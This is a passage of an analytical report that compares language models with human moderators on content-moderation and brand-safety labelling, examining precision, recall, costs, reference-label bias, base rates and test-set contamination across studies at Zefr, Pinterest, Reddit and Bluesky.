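Zefr published much more about its test than OpenAI did. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with Zefr's professional reviewers on "brand safety", or whether an advertiser would object to appearing next to a video. This task differs a little from policy labelling, because a video can be unsuitable for a whisky advertisement without breaking any platform's rules. In both tasks, though, reviewers apply written criteria to one item after another.

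The 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid by law. About a third were in English, and most of the rest were in Arabic, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and German. Zefr left out extremely graphic material. Reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video.

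The models received the same 60 seconds, plus the title, description and thumbnail. Gemini, Google's model family, took the video file directly. The GPT models and Meta's Llama could accept only still images, so they got frames from each change of shot and a transcript. Zefr turned each category into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and counted a video as risky if the model answered yes to any. The prompt told the models to work through the material step by step but allowed only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. Models of that generation reasoned in the text they wrote, so the instruction probably helped very little.

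| Rater | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on death, injury and conflict | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zefr's reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
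| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |

The Gemini models found almost every risky video but also wrongly flagged many safe ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 150 of the 677 videos that were safe according to the reference labels, while the reviewers' error rate implies that they wrongly flagged about 16. The "any yes counts" rule may partly explain this, since every extra question gives the model another chance to flag a safe video.

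GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. Its recall on death, injury and conflict was 0.64, so it missed about 100 of the 276 risky videos in that category. Its F1 there was 0.76. Because 55% of the videos in the category were risky, a rater who flagged every video would have scored 0.71. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the text alone, at 0.77, so the still frames did not help it. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.79 to 0.91 when it could see the video. Levi and colleagues suspect that this is because Gemini can process video directly, though they also consider that the GPT models may read text better and so need pictures less.

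Several mistakes came from single words. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama classed a video about a lawn care company as drug content because it was called "grass dealer". The Gemini models classed adult content about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". All six models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and all six failed to recognise a children's story told by someone in a furry costume. The models generally did worse in languages other than English. Someone watching the lawn care video probably wouldn't think of cannabis, so at least some of the gap reflects a real difference in skill.

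### Checking the reviewers against themselves

The reviewers' F1 of 0.98 needs more careful interpretation than the models' scores because the reviewers supplied most of the labels treated as correct. They labelled all the videos, and a senior colleague then verified a sample of their reviews. The human score comes from that check, so in effect it measures how often the senior reviewer kept a colleague's label.

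That favours the humans in two ways. Someone checking a finished label probably starts by assuming it is right, and will accept a borderline decision they might have made differently from scratch. And where the senior reviewer did not check, the original label became the reference, so if a reviewer misjudged a video and a model got it right, the model was marked wrong.

One video, which featured the fictional serial killer Dexter, shows how this could happen. All six models put it under death, injury and conflict. The reviewer did not, but the senior reviewer overruled that decision. Levi and colleagues present the case as a sign that models can use world knowledge, since someone who had never heard of the character might see nothing violent. If the video had fallen outside the checked sample, the six correct answers would have counted as errors. Levi and colleagues found only a few such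 cases among the labels they examined, but any among the unchecked labels would have gone unnoticed.

A second reviewer who labelled the videos without seeing the first one's answers would have provided a fairer human score. That score would almost certainly have been below 0.98, though nobody can say by how much. The bias is too small to explain why GPT-4o scored below the reviewers on the violent videos, but it could account for some of the seven-point gap between the reviewers and the best Gemini models.

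Zefr's commercial interest is less clear than OpenAI's. Companies in its field typically combine human review with machine learning, and Levi and colleagues recommend such a combination. A finding that people are more accurate and models much cheaper suits a business that offers both, though the finding may also be true.

### One reviewer, three reviewers and three models

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues scored both the reviewers and the models against labels decided by policy experts, in two policy areas that the company identifies only as A and B. They keep the absolute scores confidential. The table gives each rater's difference, in percentage points, from a single review by a trained professional who is not a policy expert. For the false positive rate, a negative difference is an improvement.

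| Rater | Area A: F1 | Area A: recall | Area A: false positive rate | Area B: F1 | Area B: recall | Area B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.7 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, with the full policy | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.3 | not given | not given | not given |
| Majority of three models | −1.8 | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
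| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5, baseline prompt | −8.5 | −8.4 | +4.5 | not given | not given | not given |

In Dobi and colleagues' table, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the single reviewer's F1 in area A and beat it by 2.4 points in area B, while a panel of three models scored below the reviewer in both. Pinterest would therefore have achieved a higher F1 by using Gemini alone than by using the panel. Dobi and colleagues nevertheless write that the best individual models trailed a single reviewer modestly and that the panel recovered most of the gap.

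The panel, which apparently combined GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude, lost recall because it decided by majority vote. In area A, GPT-5.4 and Claude rarely flagged anything, so a violation that only Gemini flagged was outvoted two to one. This also kept false alarms down, and the panel flagged fewer harmless items in area A than even the majority of three reviewers did. Pinterest uses these labels to estimate how much rule-breaking content people see. False alarms badly distort that estimate when violations are rare, so the panel may suit Pinterest's purpose despite its lower F1. It would be much less suitable for a child-safety team, which is more concerned about missing violations.

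Adding two human reviewers raised F1 by about three points, which is as large as many of the differences between a model and a person. Gemini came within 0.3 points of the three-person majority in area B but was 3.2 points behind it in area A.

The table and its notes don't include the size of the expert-labelled sets or any margin of error, so a difference of 0.2 points should count as a tie. For area A, engineers had tuned the prompts to reduce false positives, and the experts had reviewed their own labels once. If they did so because models had disagreed with them, the review could have moved the reference labels towards the models' answers. For area B, Pinterest was already using the prompt and the experts had not yet reviewed it, which makes Gemini's lead there somewhat more convincing.

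Pinterest also used these labels only for measurement, not to remove posts or accounts. An occasional wrong label matters less in an average than when it causes someone's post to be removed.

### A small difference in F1 and a large one in false alarms

Dobi and colleagues also report that in Pinterest's earlier tests, the model-based labeller came within about 3.2% of human reviewers on accuracy and 0.5% on F1, and so performed on par with human review. They cite the companion paper by Tian and colleagues for these figures, which compares models with a single reviewer on adult content.

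The numbers match the entry for GPT-4.1, which was 3.2 points below one reviewer on accuracy and 0.5 points below on F1. Its false positive rate was 20 points higher, so it would have flagged about 200 more of every 1,000 harmless items in the test than the reviewer did. The F1 scores were close because GPT-4.1 also caught more violations. Its recall was 9 points higher, which nearly offset its 10.9-point lower precision.

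The false alarm rate on the expert-labelled set is higher than it would be in everyday use. Pinterest deliberately filled the set with rare and borderline content, and its harmless items are presumably harder to recognise than ordinary images. But the labeller still raised many more false alarms than a person looking at the same items, so "on par with human review" is a poor description of it. Pinterest has since moved to newer models, and in the later tests no model's false positive rate was more than 4.5 points above the single reviewer's. The two papers may cover different policy areas, so part of that improvement could come from differences in the content tested.

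In the companion paper, Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two prompts. With the prompt written to minimise false positives, the model scored 6.8 points lower on F1 than a single reviewer. The other prompt, written to balance false positives and false negatives, put it 3.1 points ahead of the single reviewer, close to the 3.4-point lead of a three-person majority, but with a false positive rate 16.5 points higher than the single reviewer's. Changing the prompt therefore changed the model's F1 by almost 10 points, about three times what Pinterest gained by adding two more reviewers.

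Engineers had tuned both prompts on the same expert-labelled set used to score them, so their scores are probably somewhat inflated. The reviewers had no comparable chance to learn from the expert labels.

### What the labels cost

Zefr is the only one of the three to give prices in dollars. Its reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, compared with just under 2 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and just under 4 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' prices had little relation to their quality. GPT-4o scored lower than Flash-Lite but cost 15 times as much because OpenAI charged far more for each unit of input than Google did. Llama is free to download but was the most expensive model to run. Zefr ran it on a local machine and priced the running time at Google's rates for similar hardware.

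Levi and colleagues calculated the cost of the reviewers by multiplying their time by their hourly rate, and the cost of the commercial models by counting the fees for using them. Neither figure appears to include the senior reviewer's checks, the training of new staff or the engineers who built the model's pipeline. The engineers would cost a company far more than the reviewers if it had 1,500 videos, but far less if it had 15 million.

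Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people review what it flags. On their sample, this would save about 30% of the cost of reviewing everything by hand, which is less than the price gap between the model and human reviewers implies. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged roughly 960 of the 1,500 videos. Having people check those would cost about $620, and the model would add $56. The saving would be larger if risky videos made up less than half of the material, as they do on most platforms.

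Pinterest's savings figures are relative, so they depend on what the company spent before. Tian and colleagues report that it cut its labelling costs more than thirtyfold when it switched from people to models. But the old system paid three reviewers for every item, so moving to one judgement per item would account for a factor of three. Dobi and colleagues put the reduction in the cost per thousand labels at about 95%, or twentyfold. Using three models on each item would reduce the saving.

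Other large companies have reached similar conclusions about price. Thomas, a scientist at Microsoft, reported that GPT-4 labelled Bing search results better than outside contractors or the company's own workers, at a fraction of the cost. However, judging whether a web page answers a query is a different task from moderation, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. Dobi and colleagues note that Google uses language models to review advertisements. Nobody in these tests found that people were cheaper, but this evidence does not settle how good the models' labels are.

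### Whose judgement counted as correct

Experience alone does not make people agree, so a senior reviewer or policy expert may not be a safe choice for the reference. In a talk published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, Willner, who also helped write Facebook's first content policies, recalled asking twelve colleagues there which images they would report as child sexual abuse material. All were full-time employees who had done this work for a year, but when working separately they agreed only about 40% of the time.

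If Willner meant that all twelve agreed, the figure is less alarming, because twelve people who were each right 93% of the time and made their mistakes independently would be unanimous on only about 40% of the images. If he meant that two colleagues typically agreed 40% of the time, the group had hardly any common standard. He was also arguing for AI moderation and training models for it. A reference that rests on one person's judgement, as Zefr's checks apparently did, will reflect some of that person's habits. Pinterest's experts settled their labels together, which should remove some individual quirks but not the ones they share.

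In each test, the choice of reference or the way the company used it helped one side somewhat. At Zefr it helped the reviewers, so their lead is probably real but smaller than it looks. At OpenAI, any help from the revision loop went to GPT-4, which still lost to the experienced moderators. Their win is therefore the most secure result in the announcement, while the tie with the lightly trained group could overstate the model's performance. Pinterest's reference came from neither side, but its engineers had tuned some of the prompts, so the three-person majority's lead in area A is more trustworthy than the tie between Gemini and a single reviewer.

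Some of the help that models receive in these tests would also be available in real use. Tian and colleagues point out that a company can change a prompt in seconds, while retraining a worldwide staff of reviewers is slow and expensive. A platform that adopts a model will keep tuning it, so a test that forbade tuning would underestimate how well the model would perform there. It is a mistake, however, to report the score on the items used for tuning. Pinterest already adds new expert-labelled items to its collection regularly and checks its model on the latest ones. Scoring both the model and the reviewers on those items would give a better guide than any of the published figures.

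## Comparisons with decisions that platforms and communities had already made

Researchers outside a platform can rarely hire its moderators for a test, but they can often see the moderators' decisions. If a community removed a comment or a platform put a warning on a post, a researcher can treat that decision as the reference label, give a model the same content and rules, and check whether it makes the same decision. The posts are real, and the moderators didn't know that a model would later be compared with them.

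However, moderation records rarely show how a decision was made. On Reddit, the AutoModerator tool removes posts that contain phrases on a community's list, so a removal may involve no human judgement. A moderator may have approved a comment that is still up, but more likely nobody reviewed it. *LLM-Mod* (2024) gives the example of r/AskReddit, a community with 33 moderators for 44.7 million members. Studies of this kind usually count everything left up as permitted.

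### GPT-3.5 and the rules of 95 Reddit communities

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on comments from 95 subreddits, the communities that make up Reddit. Subreddit moderators are unpaid and enforce rules written for their own community, unlike crowdworkers and outsourced frontline moderators. For each subreddit, the researchers took 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 from the same period that they had not removed. GPT-3.5 was given the subreddit's description, its rules and one comment, and was prompted to output whether it would remove the comment and under which rule.

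| Subreddit | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 82% | 95% | 68% |
| Median of all 95 | 64% | 83% | 40% |
| r/askscience | 38% | 87% | 11% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the r/movies result as close to the level of human moderators. But no second moderator judged the same comments, so the study cannot show how often two r/movies moderators would have agreed.

Kumar and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss on r/askscience. That is impossible on a sample split evenly between removed and retained comments, because a rater whose flags are right 87% of the time would get more than half of it right. The three figures are consistent only if about two-thirds of the r/askscience comments had been removed. GPT-3.5's weakness there was missing nearly nine in ten of the removed comments. They suggest that moderating expert discussions takes world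 knowledge and context that the model lacked.

Some of the disagreement may have come from changes in the rules. The team downloaded them from Reddit years after the removals, and moderators in 2016 may have been enforcing different rules. The results also depended on the version of GPT-3.5. With the same prompts, median recall fell from 63% on the March 2023 version to 40% on the June version, and median precision rose from 75% to 83%.

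Two raters reviewed 244 cases from r/worldnews, a news forum, in which the model and the moderators had disagreed. They sided with the model on 48% of the comments it had flagged but the moderators had left up, including one that broke the forum's rule on personal attacks by calling another user an idiot. They also sided with it on 16% of the removals it had missed, and on about a quarter of the disagreements overall. Because the raters looked only at disagreements, they could not have found comments that the model and the moderators had both misjudged.

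Missing context caused many of the remaining errors. Kumar and colleagues reran about 4,100 wrong decisions about replies with the comment being answered included in the prompt, and this corrected 35% of them. The overall benefit is probably smaller, because they did not rerun the decisions that GPT-3.5 had got right, some of which might have changed for the worse. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes PluRule, a newer Reddit test set that pairs each rule-breaking comment with a compliant one from the same discussion, so that a model can't score well just by recognising which topics tend to attract removals.

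*LLM-Mod* also tested GPT-3.5 on subreddit rules and got similar numbers. The model passed 92.3% of 600 acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of 144 violations. It recognised a forbidden hypothetical question when the post contained "what if", but struggled with rules that depended on the writer's stance. The researchers could not retrieve removed posts through Reddit's interface, so they picked 36 of the violations by hand, wrote 47 and had ChatGPT draft the other 61. The acceptable posts were popular at the time, and the researchers assumed moderators would have removed them if they broke a rule.

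### When few posts break the rules

Moderators had removed half the comments in the main Reddit test, a far higher share than any moderator would see. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a second test on live comments in November and December 2023, keeping removed and other comments in their natural proportions. They obtained enough comments to include 62 subreddits. On average, moderators removed 2% of comments, ranging from 0.2% on r/CFB, a college football forum, to 15.7% on r/legaladvice.

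Average precision fell from 83% to 6.2%, and average recall fell from 43% to 29%. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but a rater who removed nothing would have been about 98% accurate.

Precision fell in the live test almost entirely because removed comments were rarer there. The averages imply that the model wrongly flagged roughly 9% of the unremoved comments in both tests, but the balanced test had one unremoved comment for every removed one, and the live test had about 49. With the balanced test's recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 9% if 2% of comments were removed.

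Suppose a rater labels two samples of 1,000 posts, catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless posts.

| | 500 posts break the rule | 27 posts break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 450 | 24 |
| Wrong flags | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The rater is equally skilled in both columns. It would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.3% to reach a precision of 0.90 on the second sample at the same recall.

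The 6.2% precision is probably too low, because some of the live "false positives" were violations that no moderator had noticed. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier tool, Crossmod, whose developers showed Reddit moderators comments that the tool had flagged but nobody had removed. The moderators said they would have removed 95% of them. That figure could be too high, because people may be more willing to condemn a comment once a tool has flagged it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that precision is a poor way to judge live moderation tools on Reddit, but a better conclusion is that someone has to review a sample of the flagged comments before calculating it.

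### Bluesky's public record

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, publishes the labels that its moderation service applies. Most of these labels hide a post or put a warning in front of it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used this record to build ModerationBench, which contains about 4,000 posts from 2025 in four groups of roughly equal size:

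- Random posts are a sample of everything on the network.
- Moderated posts already carried one of nine labels, in equal numbers.
- Near-moderated posts carried no label but closely resembled posts that did.
- Safe posts came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

Two authors separately judged every post against Bluesky's definitions. They agreed at a kappa of 0.81, and a third author settled most of their disagreements. The study could therefore score Bluesky's own service as one more rater instead of taking its labels as correct.

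The table shows F1 for the service and for the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which received Bluesky's label definitions, community guidelines and detailed rules. The last column shows the F1 a rater would get by flagging every post.

| Posts | Unsafe, according to the authors | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Bluesky's service | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
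| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The service scored zero on near-moderated posts because the team chose only unlabelled posts for that group, and 0.91 on moderated posts because the team chose only labelled ones. None of the four leading models flagged any safe posts.

Gemini's 0.60 on random posts is more impressive than its 0.92 on moderated posts, because flagging every moderated post would have scored only a point lower. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it flagged about two-thirds of the moderated posts that the authors considered safe. On random posts it wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the safe ones. The moderated posts were harder, though, since something about each of them had already led to a label.

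Pooling the groups hides this difference. Mazzoni and Failla combined them into a single set of 3,689 posts, 30% of them unsafe. Precision measured on that set would be a poor indicator of how a model would perform on Bluesky's ordinary traffic, where violations are about a tenth as common.

### Three posts out of 24

Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so each one has a large effect on the scores. Bluesky's service had labelled 6 of the 27 and no safe posts, which gives a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36. But Majumdar and colleagues report a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22, which would match 3 labelled posts out of 24 unsafe ones. An appendix also gives the unsafe share as 2.4%, or 24 of the 1,000 posts.

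It seems that three unsafe posts, all of which the service had caught, were left out of the scoring. They were probably videos, which the *ModerationBench* dataset includes but the paper did not test the models on. The result that Gemini nearly tripled the service's F1 therefore depends on excluding half of the unsafe posts the service caught.

The published scores imply that Gemini caught 16 of the 24 remaining posts and raised 13 false alarms, while the service caught 3 and raised none. The gap in recall between Gemini and the service is too large to be due to chance. The order of the models is less certain. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 14, two fewer than Gemini, and its F1 of 0.41 is lower than Gemini's mainly because it raised 31 false alarms.

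The reference labels for these posts are also less reliable than a kappa of 0.81 suggests. The two authors at first disagreed about 31 random posts, more than the 27 that were finally labeled unsafe. Even if both had marked all 27 as unsafe from the start, their kappa on the random posts would have been only about 0.62. They settled 21 of the 31 disagreements by discussion and left the other 10 to the third author.

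### What the service was

Outperforming Bluesky's moderation service doesn't necessarily mean outperforming people, because Majumdar and colleagues count six of its nine labels as automated: porn, sexual, sexual-figurative (for drawings), nudity, graphic media and self-harm. A commercial image classifier called Hive scores each picture, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. People apply only the other three labels (rude, intolerant and threat).

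Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked the division by measuring how long each label took to appear. The median was 5.5 seconds for porn and 8.4 days for rude. (They put sexual-figurative on the human side, because it mostly appeared after users appealed against an automated label.)

The same team found that ten of the 27 unsafe random posts were of kinds that Bluesky's automated system looks for, and that the system caught six of them. The other 17 were of kinds that Bluesky leaves to people, and nobody had labelled any of them. Bluesky reported that its users created 1.41 billion posts in 2025, and Singh and colleagues note that moderators usually review only posts that users report or that come to their attention in some other way. Most likely no moderator ever saw the 17, whereas Gemini read all of them. The test therefore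 shows the benefit of reading every post, but it does not show whether a moderator who had read the same posts would have done better or worse than Gemini.

Some of the automated misses resulted from where Bluesky set its thresholds. Singh and colleagues examined 36 other unsafe posts that the service had missed. Hive had given 22 of them a relevant score of at least 0.55, but Bluesky's rules required a higher score. Bluesky could catch more of these posts by lowering its thresholds, but this would also produce more false alarms.

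Majumdar and colleagues paid about $41 to run Gemini on the whole benchmark with the full policy, or roughly one cent a post. At that rate, running it on every Bluesky post for a year would cost about $14 million. If Gemini kept the error rate it had on the random posts, it would also raise around 50,000 false alarms a day, which someone would have to review or let stand.

### The gain from detailed rules

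Majumdar and colleagues gave the models four versions of the policy. The shortest, at 242 words, only defined each label, and models given it flagged far more random posts than the authors had. Adding 1,198 words on what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding another 1,574 words of principles from Bluesky's community guidelines helped less consistently.

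Bluesky does not publish the instructions it gives its human moderators, so the team had Claude write much of the prompt's detail from Hive's documentation and took some phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. Under one of the resulting exemptions, crude language is not "rude" unless it attacks a person or group. The team had followed the same principle in its own labelling, so part of the gain may come from the prompt matching its codebook more closely. A platform could get the same benefit by giving a model its moderators' codebook.

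The best model, Gemini, did about as well with examples of past decisions as with written rules. It scored 0.59 on random posts when given label definitions and ten typical moderated posts for each label, but this cost nearly three times as much.

### The labels that people apply

The missing conversation becomes a serious problem for the labels that do come from people. Singh and colleagues report that, in what appear to be the same 1,000 moderated posts, the annotators always agreed that posts labelled porn were unsafe. They agreed 89% of the time for threat, 67% for intolerant, and only 51% for rude.

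Almost all of the rude posts (97%) were replies, and the annotators saw them without the posts they answered. Bluesky's moderators may well have seen the whole exchange, yet ModerationBench counts about half of their "rude" decisions as mistakes. A model that also sees only the reply can probably agree with the annotators more easily than the moderators can.

Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* by leaving out replies. They took 520 English text posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 with no label. More than 80% of the labels they studied had arrived at least a day after the post, which suggests that people applied them. Two of the authors labelled all 1,306 posts, and so did seven models, including GPT-5 and three that can run on a single consumer graphics card.

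Any two of the three human sources (Bluesky and the two authors) agreed on 83% to 92% of the posts, and the models agreed with each of those sources on 84% to 91%. This is the closest that the Bluesky studies come to comparing models with working moderators, and on rudeness the two were roughly tied. However, Microsoft's content filter blocked 136 of the posts sent to GPT-5, and Chou and colleagues counted every block as a "yes", so some of GPT-5's correct answers may have come from the filter.

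The tie also comes from a sample in which 40% of the posts had the label. In Chou and colleagues' sample of 4.3 million English text posts, only 26 posts did. The models labeled posts that all three human sources considered acceptable as "rude" 4% to 9% of the time. Applied to all 4.3 million posts, even the best model would probably flag well over 100,000 acceptable ones.

People may not agree on which answer is better when models differ. Majumdar and colleagues examined moderated posts that two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had labeled differently. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labeled it a threat because it advocated violence, and Qwen labeled it safe as a general political opinion. For each post, two of the authors separately chose the better decision, or answered "both" or "neither". Their kappa was 0.27 for the better decision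 and 0.25 for which model had cited the policy better. Where one model's label was "rude" and the other's was "safe", the two authors agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

These were the hardest posts in the set, so a low kappa was unsurprising. But the authors knew the policy well and had labelled thousands of posts under it. A model's score on such posts depends heavily on who supplied the reference label.

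### False alarms in a measured rate

Base rates also matter when a platform uses a model to estimate how common violations are, as Pinterest does. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. If θ is the true share of views that go to violating content, r is the model's recall and f is its false positive rate, then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term represents the violations that the model catches, and the second represents the harmless content it wrongly flags. In Dobi and colleagues' example, θ is 0.1%, r is 0.90 and f is 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 go to violating content. The model catches 900 of these and wrongly flags 999 harmless views, so the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. Perfect recall would make the estimate slightly worse by raising it to 0.2%.

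When violations are more common, misses and false alarms can largely cancel out in an estimate of prevalence. On ModerationBench's random posts, Gemini flagged about 3.0%, a reasonable estimate of the true share of about 2.4%. But nearly half of the flags were wrong, so a platform that hid every flagged post would have hidden 13 acceptable ones.

If a platform knows r and f, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

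θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

A very small f is hard to measure. Suppose Pinterest checked the model in the example on 10,000 harmless items. It would expect ten false alarms, but by chance it could easily see anywhere from 5 to 18. The corrected estimate could then range from about 0.16% down to 0.01%, when the true value is 0.1%.

Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of that rate. They estimate r and f from items sampled in the same way as the main data, because a test set of unusually hard or easy items would give the wrong error rates. They also treat sudden rises with suspicion, since false alarms push the figure upwards. Before accepting that violations have increased, Pinterest has the model label the same items again and sends policy experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

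## How the choice of test items affects the result

A model can score very differently on two samples, even if they have the same base rate. Its training data may have included the items or even their labels, a problem researchers call contamination. The researchers may also have dropped the posts that human raters disagreed about, which tend to be the hardest.

### Text, labels and codebooks

In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of contamination. A model may have seen a dataset's text, its labels, or the guidelines its coders followed, and each would help it in a different way.

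A model trained on a post without its label may recognise the wording or have information about the news story behind it, but it still has to determine whether the post breaks the rule. The text gives away the answer only when it comes with information that reveals it, such as the senators' names on the tweets in Törnberg's party-guessing task.

Exposure to labels is more serious, because a model can repeat a remembered label without applying the rule. It would also repeat the coders' mistakes and be scored as correct, while a person who read those posts correctly would be marked wrong. Sainz and colleagues consider an experiment completely invalid if the model has trained on the labels of the test items. If it has seen only the labels in the dataset's training portion, the test can still be useful, but the result is not zero-shot.

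Exposure to the codebook probably matters least in a moderation test, because the prompt usually contains the policy. A model could still benefit from having seen a longer public version with more examples.

Test items can also reach a model indirectly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions as possible routes. Researchers may also supply the items by sending them to a chatbot whose owner trains on what users type. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's scores on a stance-labelling test rose after an earlier study had sent it the test items. The paper acknowledges that the scores may have risen because the newer version of ChatGPT was a better model.

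### How much exposure raises a score

The clearest evidence comes from researchers who contaminated models on purpose. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation test items to the training data of two models, one with a billion parameters and one with eight billion. When they included each sentence together with its translation, the larger model's scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. Including only the sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. The larger model's scores rose about 2.5 times as much as the smaller one's on average, which suggests that contamination could inflate the scores of today's far larger models even more.

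Translation is very different from moderation, where the answer is one word. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) included a closer task, labelling film-review snippets as positive or negative. A very small model scored 48.3% without contamination, 54.9% after training on the test texts, and 51.0% after training on the texts with their labels. However, 55.8% of the items were positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three scores. The results are therefore not good evidence that exposure to the texts matters more than exposure to the labels, and they provide almost no evidence about a model that can do the task.

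In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much seeing the test answers during training raises a model's accuracy. He wrote 2,048 families of programming tasks, each with four options, and made the correct option depend on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. He used two separately trained versions of each model and showed each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that every task had a result with exposure and one without. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the level of guessing, and exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks, so paraphrasing an old test set does not rule out gains from leaked answers.

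Moderation scores can't be corrected by subtracting those figures. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, and the size of the gain also depended on how strongly Singh applied the extra training. His tasks were impossible without the leaked fact, whereas a model can label most posts by reading the policy.

A little arithmetic gives a better idea of what contamination could do to a comparison with people. Suppose a model would label a share *a* of the items correctly by itself, and remembers the reference labels of a share *m*, chosen at random. Its score is then

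score = a + m(1 − a)

If a model has memorized the labels for a tenth of the test items and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 82%. That two-point gain is enough to turn a narrow loss to a human rater into a tie. A 25-point lead is much harder to explain this way, because a model would need to have memorized 56% of the labels perfectly to go from 55% to 80%.

No study has measured how much contamination changed the gap between a model and human raters at moderation or text annotation. Such a study would need the same people and the same model to label two matching sets of posts, one from before the model's training data ended and one from after. Kocyigit and colleagues made a similar comparison for translation, but without human raters. They tested their models on a contaminated set and a newer, clean one, and the gains were up to 26 BLEU points larger on the contaminated set.

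### Newer items and random samples

The simplest precaution is to use posts written after the model's training data ended, as Gilardi and colleagues tried to do with their tweets from January 2023. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) recommend using such texts with a model whose weights are published and fixed, in *Large Language Models*, an econometric guide to using these systems in research. A company can update a closed model without announcing it, so the advertised end date of its training data is less reliable.

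A new item may also repeat old wording. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, notes that versions of several problems from a 2025 mathematics contest were online before the contest. Memes and stock insults repeat far more than contest problems do. A model may also do worse on newer posts because they contain new slang or cover a new topic, so a drop in the score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the older ones.

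Ludwig and colleagues also state when leakage biases a score. For each text, they compare the probability that it is in the training data with the same probability once one knows that the researcher picked it:

leakage = P(in training data, given that the researcher picked it) / P(in training data) − 1

Suppose an ordinary post has a 10% chance of being in the training data, and a post in a popular hate-speech dataset has a 40% chance. The leakage term is then 3, and the model's score is too high if it also does better on texts it has seen. If the researcher instead draws posts at random from a complete archive, the term is zero, because the draw doesn't depend on what the model's developer collected.

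A random sample of last year's posts gives a fair estimate of how the model would label all of last year's posts, including any it trained on. But a platform usually wants to know how the model will label next month's posts, and it needs to test the model on new posts to estimate that.

### Asking a model to finish a test item

When researchers can't inspect the training data, they often test whether the model can recite an item. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) describes one procedure. Researchers tell the model the name of the dataset and the portion the item comes from, give it the beginning of the item and any label, and ask for the rest as it appeared in the dataset. They then ask for a continuation without naming the dataset. If the first response matches the original item much more closely than the second, that suggests the model was trained on the dataset.

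Ludwig and colleagues ran a simpler version on GPT-4o. They gave it the first half of each description in a sample of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and it completed 344 of them exactly. Given the first half of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, it completed 60 exactly. Telling GPT-4o to ignore information from after the relevant date barely reduced the number of exact completions for the bills (to 330) and did not reduce it for the headlines (73).

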